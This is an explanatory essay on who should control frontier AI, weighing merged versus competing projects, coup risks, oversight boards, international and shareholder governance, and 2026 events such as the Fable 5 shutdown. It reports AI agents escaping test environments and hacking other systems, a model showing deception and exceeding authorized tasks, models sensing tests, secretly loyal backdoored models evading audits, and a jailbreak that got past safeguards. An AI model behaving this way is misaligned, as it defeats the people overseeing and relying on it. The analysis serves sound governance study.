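A single project would have one security system to maintain instead of several, a bigger budget and closer government help. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect its model weights to be harder to steal. But spies would also want them more and might start sooner, before the defences were ready. The project could also give spies more people to bribe, for example if three companies with 100 staff each became a project with 1,000.

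Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 study of ways to verify AI agreements, thinks separate companies are clearly easier to steal from. In his example, hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a merged project. If there are three companies instead, the hackers must divide their effort, and their chance falls to 33% at each company, but they have a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. For the three companies to be as safe as the merged project, the chance at each would have to be about 21%. Scher's comparison treats a theft from any company as equally harmful. That is roughly right if the companies' models are equally good, which they would need to be for the companies to balance one another's power.

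The government could reduce the difference in security by requiring strong measures at every company or providing them itself. One Forethought author expected the government could protect two to five projects at close to the highest standard. A merger would probably do more to keep the weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

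### The case against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson find it unclear how a merger would affect the race with China or the risk of theft, but they lean against one because it would concentrate power. Rival companies employ people with the expertise to recognize and expose one another's misconduct. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself and leave everybody else far behind. A single project would also be closer to the government, because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five.

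A merged project could have safeguards, such as a rule letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a government could reverse such a rule, while competing companies have to keep selling to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan to stop the project from ignoring its safeguards once it had enormous power.

They call the overall question very unclear and list findings that would change their minds, such as evidence that several companies can't all be secured or that regulators can't restrain competition. Their judgement also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do.

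Some supporters say a merger is inevitable, so people should focus on designing a good one. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If AGI would earn more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also get what they need through contracts, as they do with arms makers. If one company pulled far ahead, a regulator could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. This would limit the leader's power but, like Buterin's mandatory diffusion, would also put powerful models in more hands.

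### One more gamble

Scher's main objection uses Bostrom's urn. Each project that builds AGI draws a ball, and the ball may be a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with three projects and 26% with six. Scher thinks attack is easier than defence, so a safe system from one company would give little protection against a dangerous one built by another company three months later. He would prefer a single careful project that used each safe system for research on making the next one safer. The project would have to be careful, because one that trained six models in a row at the same 5% would run the same 26% risk.

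Davidson replied that one good project might make the others safer, either by finding a reliable way to make AI safe and sharing it, or by demonstrating a danger so clearly that its rivals and regulators had to act. Scher doubted that companies would share their methods, because they guard their trade secrets and, he thought, had published little safety research that competitors could use in their products.

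The disagreement is largely about whether one success is enough or one failure is fatal. The table shows how much this matters if each project has an independent 40% chance of making its AI safe, a figure Davidson used as an illustration.

| Number of projects | Chance of a good outcome if one success is enough | Chance of a good outcome if one failure is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
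| 3 | 78% | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Davidson thinks the middle column describes AI for the next few years, but that the last column could apply instead once AI can design weapons that would end civilization. By 2025 he thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Scher also argued that regulation strict enough to restrain the companies would amount to centralization. It would centralize decisions, since one body would determine who could train what. But the companies would still hold their models separately, so each would keep the staff and systems to notice if another company or the regulator abused its power.

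### How a few people could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how the concentration of power could lead to a dictatorship. It argues that the most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government. In August 1991 the plot against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Suppose a coup needs the help of 50 people in key posts, and each independently has a 95% chance of going along. The chance that all 50 would is about 8%. If copies of one AI system did those jobs, the plotter would need only that system to obey.

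Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this protection could disappear:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** An army or ministry could replace its staff with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge, whether or not the orders are legal. This could happen openly, as ordinary cost-cutting.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Somebody involved in training a model could make it secretly serve them. It might do its job normally for years, perhaps inside the armed forces, until it had a chance to help. Every copy would have the same flaw.
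- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could have far better AI than anyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They could use it to gain power gradually until they were able to stage a coup.

A merger would make exclusive access easier to get, because no rival would have comparable systems. It would probably also make hidden loyalties harder to detect, because fewer outside experts could look for them. However, fierce competition could help a plotter too, since a chief executive in a hurry has an excuse to skip checks.

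Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest models with several parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Merging the projects would make it nearly impossible to buy from independent suppliers. Even if many companies adapted the merged project's models, a secret loyalty in the originals could survive in every version. Audits would also be difficult, because the loyalty would be designed to escape detection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them.

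An online comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters who replaced people with AI would have few people left to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, so preventing human coups may also reduce the risk that AI escapes control.

### What 272 experts expected

The choice between one project and several depends partly on whether concentrated power is a greater danger than competition or runaway AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 dangers from AI between 2025 and 2030. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds from September to November 2025 in which the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The table gives the average estimates for four of the dangers, where a catastrophe means, for example,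 more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Danger | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

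Without precautions, the experts saw similar danger from concentrated power and competition, but they expected precautions to cut the danger from competition by more than half and the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. This fits Hadshar and Davidson's view that governments can restrain a race without a merger, while concentrated power is harder to undo. The support is indirect because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about a merger and left each expert to imagine the precautions.

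The estimates are probably too high. Participants rated only the dangers they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than skilled forecasters do. The $100 billion threshold is also low, at about ten times the estimated cost of the NotPetya attack. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The 11% covers severe inequality as well as coups.

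### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is wise and asks how a US government project could be made safer. Under the proposal, Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with legal power to block the project's next step. Engineers would need the board's approval before training a large model, after pre-training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to new systems. Each time, they would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

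As with Sah and Stiglitz's fallible judges, a supermajority rule works well only if the members make independent mistakes, which is hard to ensure when they all receive the same secret briefings. Hastings-Woodhouse models the AI board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members, with no more than three from one party. That board can only advise the Energy Department, while the AI board could veto decisions.

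Any employee could immediately halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The person who carried out the order would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of it. The president could also order a halt. If each of a thousand employees had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. This is tolerable because managers could end a mistaken pause within hours.

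The board would judge only whether a system was technically safe, not what the government did with it, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the proposal's scope. The board would therefore guard against misjudgement and loss of control much better than against abuse. The president would nominate its members, but is also one of the people most likely to misuse the project.

### Votes modelled on Intelsat

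Designs for an international AI project try to prevent abuse by giving several governments a share of control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, draws on the example of Intelsat, the organization that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, although it could have built the system alone.

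The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and under the rules its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes from other members totaling at least 12.5%. For some of these, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not permanently block it on their own.

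Intelsat reached the whole world by 1969. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%. American officials had expected to lose influence, and they accepted this in exchange for a quick start because they wanted an early success in the space race.

MacAskill applies the model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to train the most advanced models, and members would stop training such models outside it. The United States would own 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the limits on training, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Countries that broke the limits would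 lose all trade in AI. China could join but would not be a founder, so the project, unlike the Baruch Plan, could begin without a rival's consent.

The United States could settle most questions alone. Major ones, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could reach two-thirds of the votes by itself, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the entire 23% and only the other shares counted, it would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. The founders' rule is the stronger check, since any four of the nine could block a major decision, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that rule out.

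The proposal would also place half of the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six of the nine founders had to cooperate to unlock them. But a model ordinarily has to be decrypted to run, so this protects a stored copy better than one in use.

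The arrangement would expire within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, and the members would then negotiate permanent rules. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that the deadline matters because, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it was in effect a world government, and nobody yet knows how to design a good one. It also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes, because a government could otherwise gain votes by mass-producing digital citizens. However, Intelsat's members expected the American lead to shrink before they renegotiated, while AGI might make it grow, so by the deadline the United States might have no reason to give anything up.

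### Shares instead of seats

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He sees the present system as an imperfect version of this. Investors everywhere would have a financial reason to oppose any government that tried to seize a company. Courts also already protect property, whereas a new treaty organization would be untested. Governments that might otherwise race against a company or sabotage it could own part of it instead, perhaps up to 20% each.

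Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any of it, the worldwide coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96. The coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal, though still extremely unequal.

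Votes could be distributed much less equally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries ten and a third carries 1,000. If 1% of all shares were in the third class, 9% in the second and the rest ordinary, the owners of that 1% would have 85% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the basic design doesn't guarantee this.

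The government of the company's home country could block a dangerous product or stop development altogether. It would also promise not to nationalize the company or force foreign owners to sell. If it broke that promise, other governments could, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory. In a more technical version of this last resort, several parties acting together could switch off the hardware remotely.

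Forethought's note on world government argues that any private project has a weakness because company boards were not designed to govern political power. AI built by a company would by default answer to the company's chief executive or board, and the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. But a company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government has an army and can step in.

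### What would make the limits stick

| Design | Who votes | Who can stop the project | What enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Technical experts chosen by the president, probably with Senate approval | Any employee, the president or the board | An act of Congress |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member governments, with 52% of shares for the United States | Any founder with a working switch | Divided weights, data centres abroad and allied control of chip supplies |
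| Open global investment | Shareholders | The home government | Property law, investors' interests and data centres abroad |

An act of Congress restrains a project only while officials obey it, and property law protects investors only while courts can enforce their rulings. Neither would be reliable against people who could already stage a coup. Foreign control of switches and data centres depends less on the goodwill of the people running the project. Barnard, Oppenheimer and their colleagues had the same idea for nuclear plants in 1946. The drawback, as with Buterin's weekly signatures, is that any founder could stop the project by mistake or to win a concession.

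Allies also have to obtain these powers early. At present the United States cannot build advanced AI without Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, so it has a reason to accept limits. Hadshar and MacAskill point out that this dependence could end if the United States developed its own chip industry or owned enough chips to build AGI.

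## Who controls the strongest AI models in 2026

No government has merged the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. But a frontier model now has to pass several gates before it reaches users. At each gate, an official or an executive can stop the model, delay it or limit who may use it. Most of the government gates are less than a year old. The table lists the most worrying failure for each gate, judging by the events of 2026.

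| Gate | Who decides | Most worrying failure | What outsiders can see | How to contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's supply chain label | The defense secretary | Abuse | Court filings and rulings | Federal courts |
| US early-access review | The director of the National Security Agency | Misjudgement, abuse | The president's order, but not the rules or the test | No enforceable rights under the order |
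| US export-control letter | The Commerce Department | Misjudgement, abuse | Company statements and press reports | Mostly private negotiation |
| EU enforcement | The European Commission | Misjudgement | The law and formal decisions | A hearing, then the EU's courts |
| Company release decision | Executives | Production, loss | Whatever the company publishes | No formal route |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

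The year's first dispute was about what a government may do with a model. The US armed forces already used Anthropic's model, Claude, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. After months of talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would label the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The label, which officials usually reserve for foreign adversaries, allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work.

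OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). One company's refusal does little to restrain a government that has several suppliers. If each of three suppliers independently refused an improper request half the time, at least one would agree 87.5% of the time. Implying that OpenAI accepted such a request may be unfair, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

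Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one version of the label as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government's case contradictory because, days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology.

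The appeals court in Washington upheld the other version of the supply chain risk designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused authorized work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, though that is true of every company that supplies an AI model.

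Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that the reasons came after the decision, since Hegseth signed the formal finding four days after announcing the result (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

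The courts have made this the most transparent of the American controls. Both sides had to state their reasons on the record, and a judge could compare them with what officials had said at the time. But Anthropic waited six months for its first final ruling, and the label that survived still applies.

### Early access by invitation

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities. A classified test measures those abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which officials help to choose.

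An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before the start, reportedly after technology leaders objected. One of their worries was that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. The final order rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing. Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have created such a system alone, because the order relies on no statute that would permit it.

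The NSA understands hacking better than any civilian office, but its role as judge of AI models gives it the same conflict of interest it has with ciphers, because it could use the models it reviews to break into foreign systems.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much less targeted step. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for all users, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

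The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly persuaded Fable 5 to do security work that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it conceded that someone would probably find a far more general jailbreak eventually. A White House official told Politico that the directive was a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

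Outsiders cannot tell who misjudged the danger, because the government published neither its evidence nor the letter. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes export rules. The legal basis was also doubtful. A category of export controls written for model weights would have been a better fit, but as Harvard Law Review explains, the Trump administration had abolished the rule that would have created it. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court.

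The department allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Because the agreement was private, other companies cannot tell from it what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

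### The argument that this is licensing

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman, its CEO, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

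Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the government now licenses frontier models in all but name. He made the argument in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). A company that has watched a rival lose its best product overnight will probably not treat a government request as optional. The argument is persuasive for American companies that sell access to models they run themselves, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is weaker for companies that publish their models' weights, because nobody can switch off a model after its weights are public.

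Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified and that a president may sometimes need that power, but he objects to the secrecy. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, and The Information reported in November that they were still refusing to release information about it. Conner points out that the administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He has no evidence that either has happened, but under the present arrangement the public might never find out.

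De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the need for review and shows that the government can keep its methods secret and still publish its rules. For decades it published the key lengths and chip speeds that triggered export controls while keeping its assessments classified. The old 40-bit limit on exported ciphers was a bad rule, but companies knew how to obey it and outsiders could prove it was too weak, neither of which is possible with a secret threshold for AI.

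On 4 October Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Like the heads of the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, Clayton answers to the president. Involving more agencies may add expertise, but it does little to prevent abuse if one person can direct them all. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation of AI. The government has thus been tightening its informal control while resisting laws that would limit that control.

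### The European Commission's powers

The European Union wrote its rules down first. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their makers. The Next Web reported that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

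Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the penalty. These steps protect against abuse much better than a letter sent at 5:21 pm, and anyone can read the law the Commission is applying.

On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, four months after its enforcement powers under the AI Act began. The investigations would concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from the companies' test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission's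 clearest power begins only after the most dangerous experiments are over. The Commission also has no authority over military uses and cannot stop a company from training a model in California.

### Companies as gatekeepers

AI companies decide whether to build a model, how to test it and whether to release it, often before any government has a say. In April Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared the model with selected partners instead, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Those partners could repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. But Anthropic also chose who got this protection first, and organizations it left out had nobody to appeal to.

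OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news. Shelving a flagship model is evidence that the company's internal check works at least some of the time. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so it could also lower the standard when a rival is ahead.

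Anthropic has gone further by slowing its own work. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. One would expect a small effect when the company continues smaller experiments and its rivals do not stop. A company can use a pause to make its own model safer, but it cannot slow the field by much, which is the main argument for a gate that binds every company at once.

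### What went wrong inside the companies

The escaped agents are the clearest case of a centre losing control of what it made. To their credit, the companies disclosed the incidents themselves, but the public still depends on them to notice and admit failures. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which studies AI law, argues that voluntary reports have proven insufficient. Arnold wants companies to be required to report incidents, and wants officials to be able to investigate serious ones and see how companies use models internally.

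Staff are the other source of information. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

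The public evidence does not show who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may become more careful about what they tell outsiders, and the three said they feared that people had already become less willing to disagree openly. Sagan found that American nuclear crews kept quiet in a similar way. Outside evaluators need to be able to talk to staff even if management objects, and the law could protect that access.

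Control at the top of Anthropic is also hard to contest. According to the company's 26 October filing to sell shares to the public, a trust whose members may not directly own Anthropic stock has the power to elect most of the board. On almost everything else, one special share carries 50.1% of the votes. A company belonging to the seven founders holds that share, and their control ends only once the number of founders in that company has stayed below three for 90 days. Outside investors could own most of the stock and still lose nearly every vote. Bostrom's design for open investment in AI would also allow this.

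The arrangement could make safety delays easier because shareholders who wanted faster growth could not remove the people who ordered the delay. It would protect the founders equally well if they misjudged a danger or abused their position. The trust is a partial check because it can change the board, but the company can amend the trust.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls can be used to recall an open-weight model, because its weights are public and anyone with suitable computers can run or alter it. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped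 a major coding leaderboard that month, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though coding results are weak evidence of other abilities.

These lags put a rough limit on what a gate can achieve. If open models keep trailing by six to eight months, they should match Mythos Preview's April abilities between October and December 2026, and Fable 5's by February 2027. A 30-day government review takes up about an eighth to a sixth of that lead. The lead is still useful, since six months is three times as long as defenders had between Microsoft's fix and WannaCry, but it helps only defenders who use the time.

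The June shutdown is the best recent argument for publishing weights. Customers around the world lost two models in an evening because of a letter they could not read. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that an American "switch" would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. No one can remotely switch off a downloaded model. It can also run in a hospital that is not allowed to send data abroad, and researchers can examine it for faults without the developer's permission. Openly available models also make it harder for a few officials or executives to keep a large technical lead, which Davidson and his co-authors describe as one route to a coup.

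In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, according to the National Law Review. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most users do, so the share elsewhere is likely to be lower. Still, each unexplained restriction on an American model gives foreign customers another reason to move to models that Washington has no control over.

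The June dispute also gives a reason not to publish model weights. Anthropic admitted that no company could prevent every jailbreak, but defended Fable 5 on the grounds that the company watched for attacks, kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate them and could cut off an attacker. A developer that publishes its weights gives up all three protections, and users can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. Publication also lets everyone with the necessary hardware hold the model, instead of one company, and nobody can reverse this. An open model may also carry a hidden loyalty that its users cannot easily detect.

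How much harm this does depends on what attackers gain from a model. By July 2026 the best open models were more capable than the models used in the trial of biology novices, so the trial's result offers little reassurance about the newer ones. In hacking, the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends on who can act on a discovery faster.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case how openly to release each model, with more openness for those that a rigorous assessment shows to be safe. A developer could let vetted researchers study a model before anyone could download it. The proposal has the same weakness as DNA screening, because a company that skips the assessment can release its model first and win users from developers that wait.

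American law cannot easily close the gap either. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is still unsettled whether weights are speech, as some courts found computer code to be in the 1990s. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. The Supreme Court set such protections for film censorship in 1965, requiring censors to decide quickly, face prompt court review and bear the burden of proof. The June letter met none of these requirements.

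Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Two obvious chokepoints are the advanced chips used in training and the moment before release. The US government has some power over the chips that reach China, but none over a Chinese company's decision to publish a model.

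### Resilience instead of gates

If capable models will spread anyway, a society can put more effort into withstanding their misuse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a research organization built on this idea. They chart opinions about AI on two axes: how seriously people take its power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organizations need to change.

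Many AI executives take AI's power seriously but neglect the obstacles. Kapoor and his co-authors think the same is true of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe. Other people insist that AI must fit existing professions and rules, and treat the obstacles as a reason to change nothing. STABL's founders want to take both the power and the obstacles seriously. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

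Their approach to dangerous uses relies on a broad set of defences, and making the models themselves safe is only one of them. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which warned that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble electricity or the internet.

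Resilience is less vulnerable to misjudgement than access restrictions are, because it does not depend on anyone predicting which model is dangerous. It also gives officials no list of approved users to manipulate. But institutions can fail to carry it out, as WannaCry showed, and it offers little protection against a weapon for which no defence exists. The founders ask for "serious reforms" to institutions, and such reforms usually take years.

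Their case therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. They expect rapid progress but see a widening gap between open-ended work and tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced very quickly. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If the gap closes soon and AI begins to speed up its own development, hospitals and utilities could fall behind faster than anyone could reform them.

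Gates on model release can work alongside efforts to build resilience. Executive Order 14409 tells officials to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes repairs, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, in some cases including frontier models. These organizations are the least able to protect themselves when an open model catches up with the frontier. If a review delays a model's release by 30 days, the delay is most useful when officials spend it getting the repairs installed.
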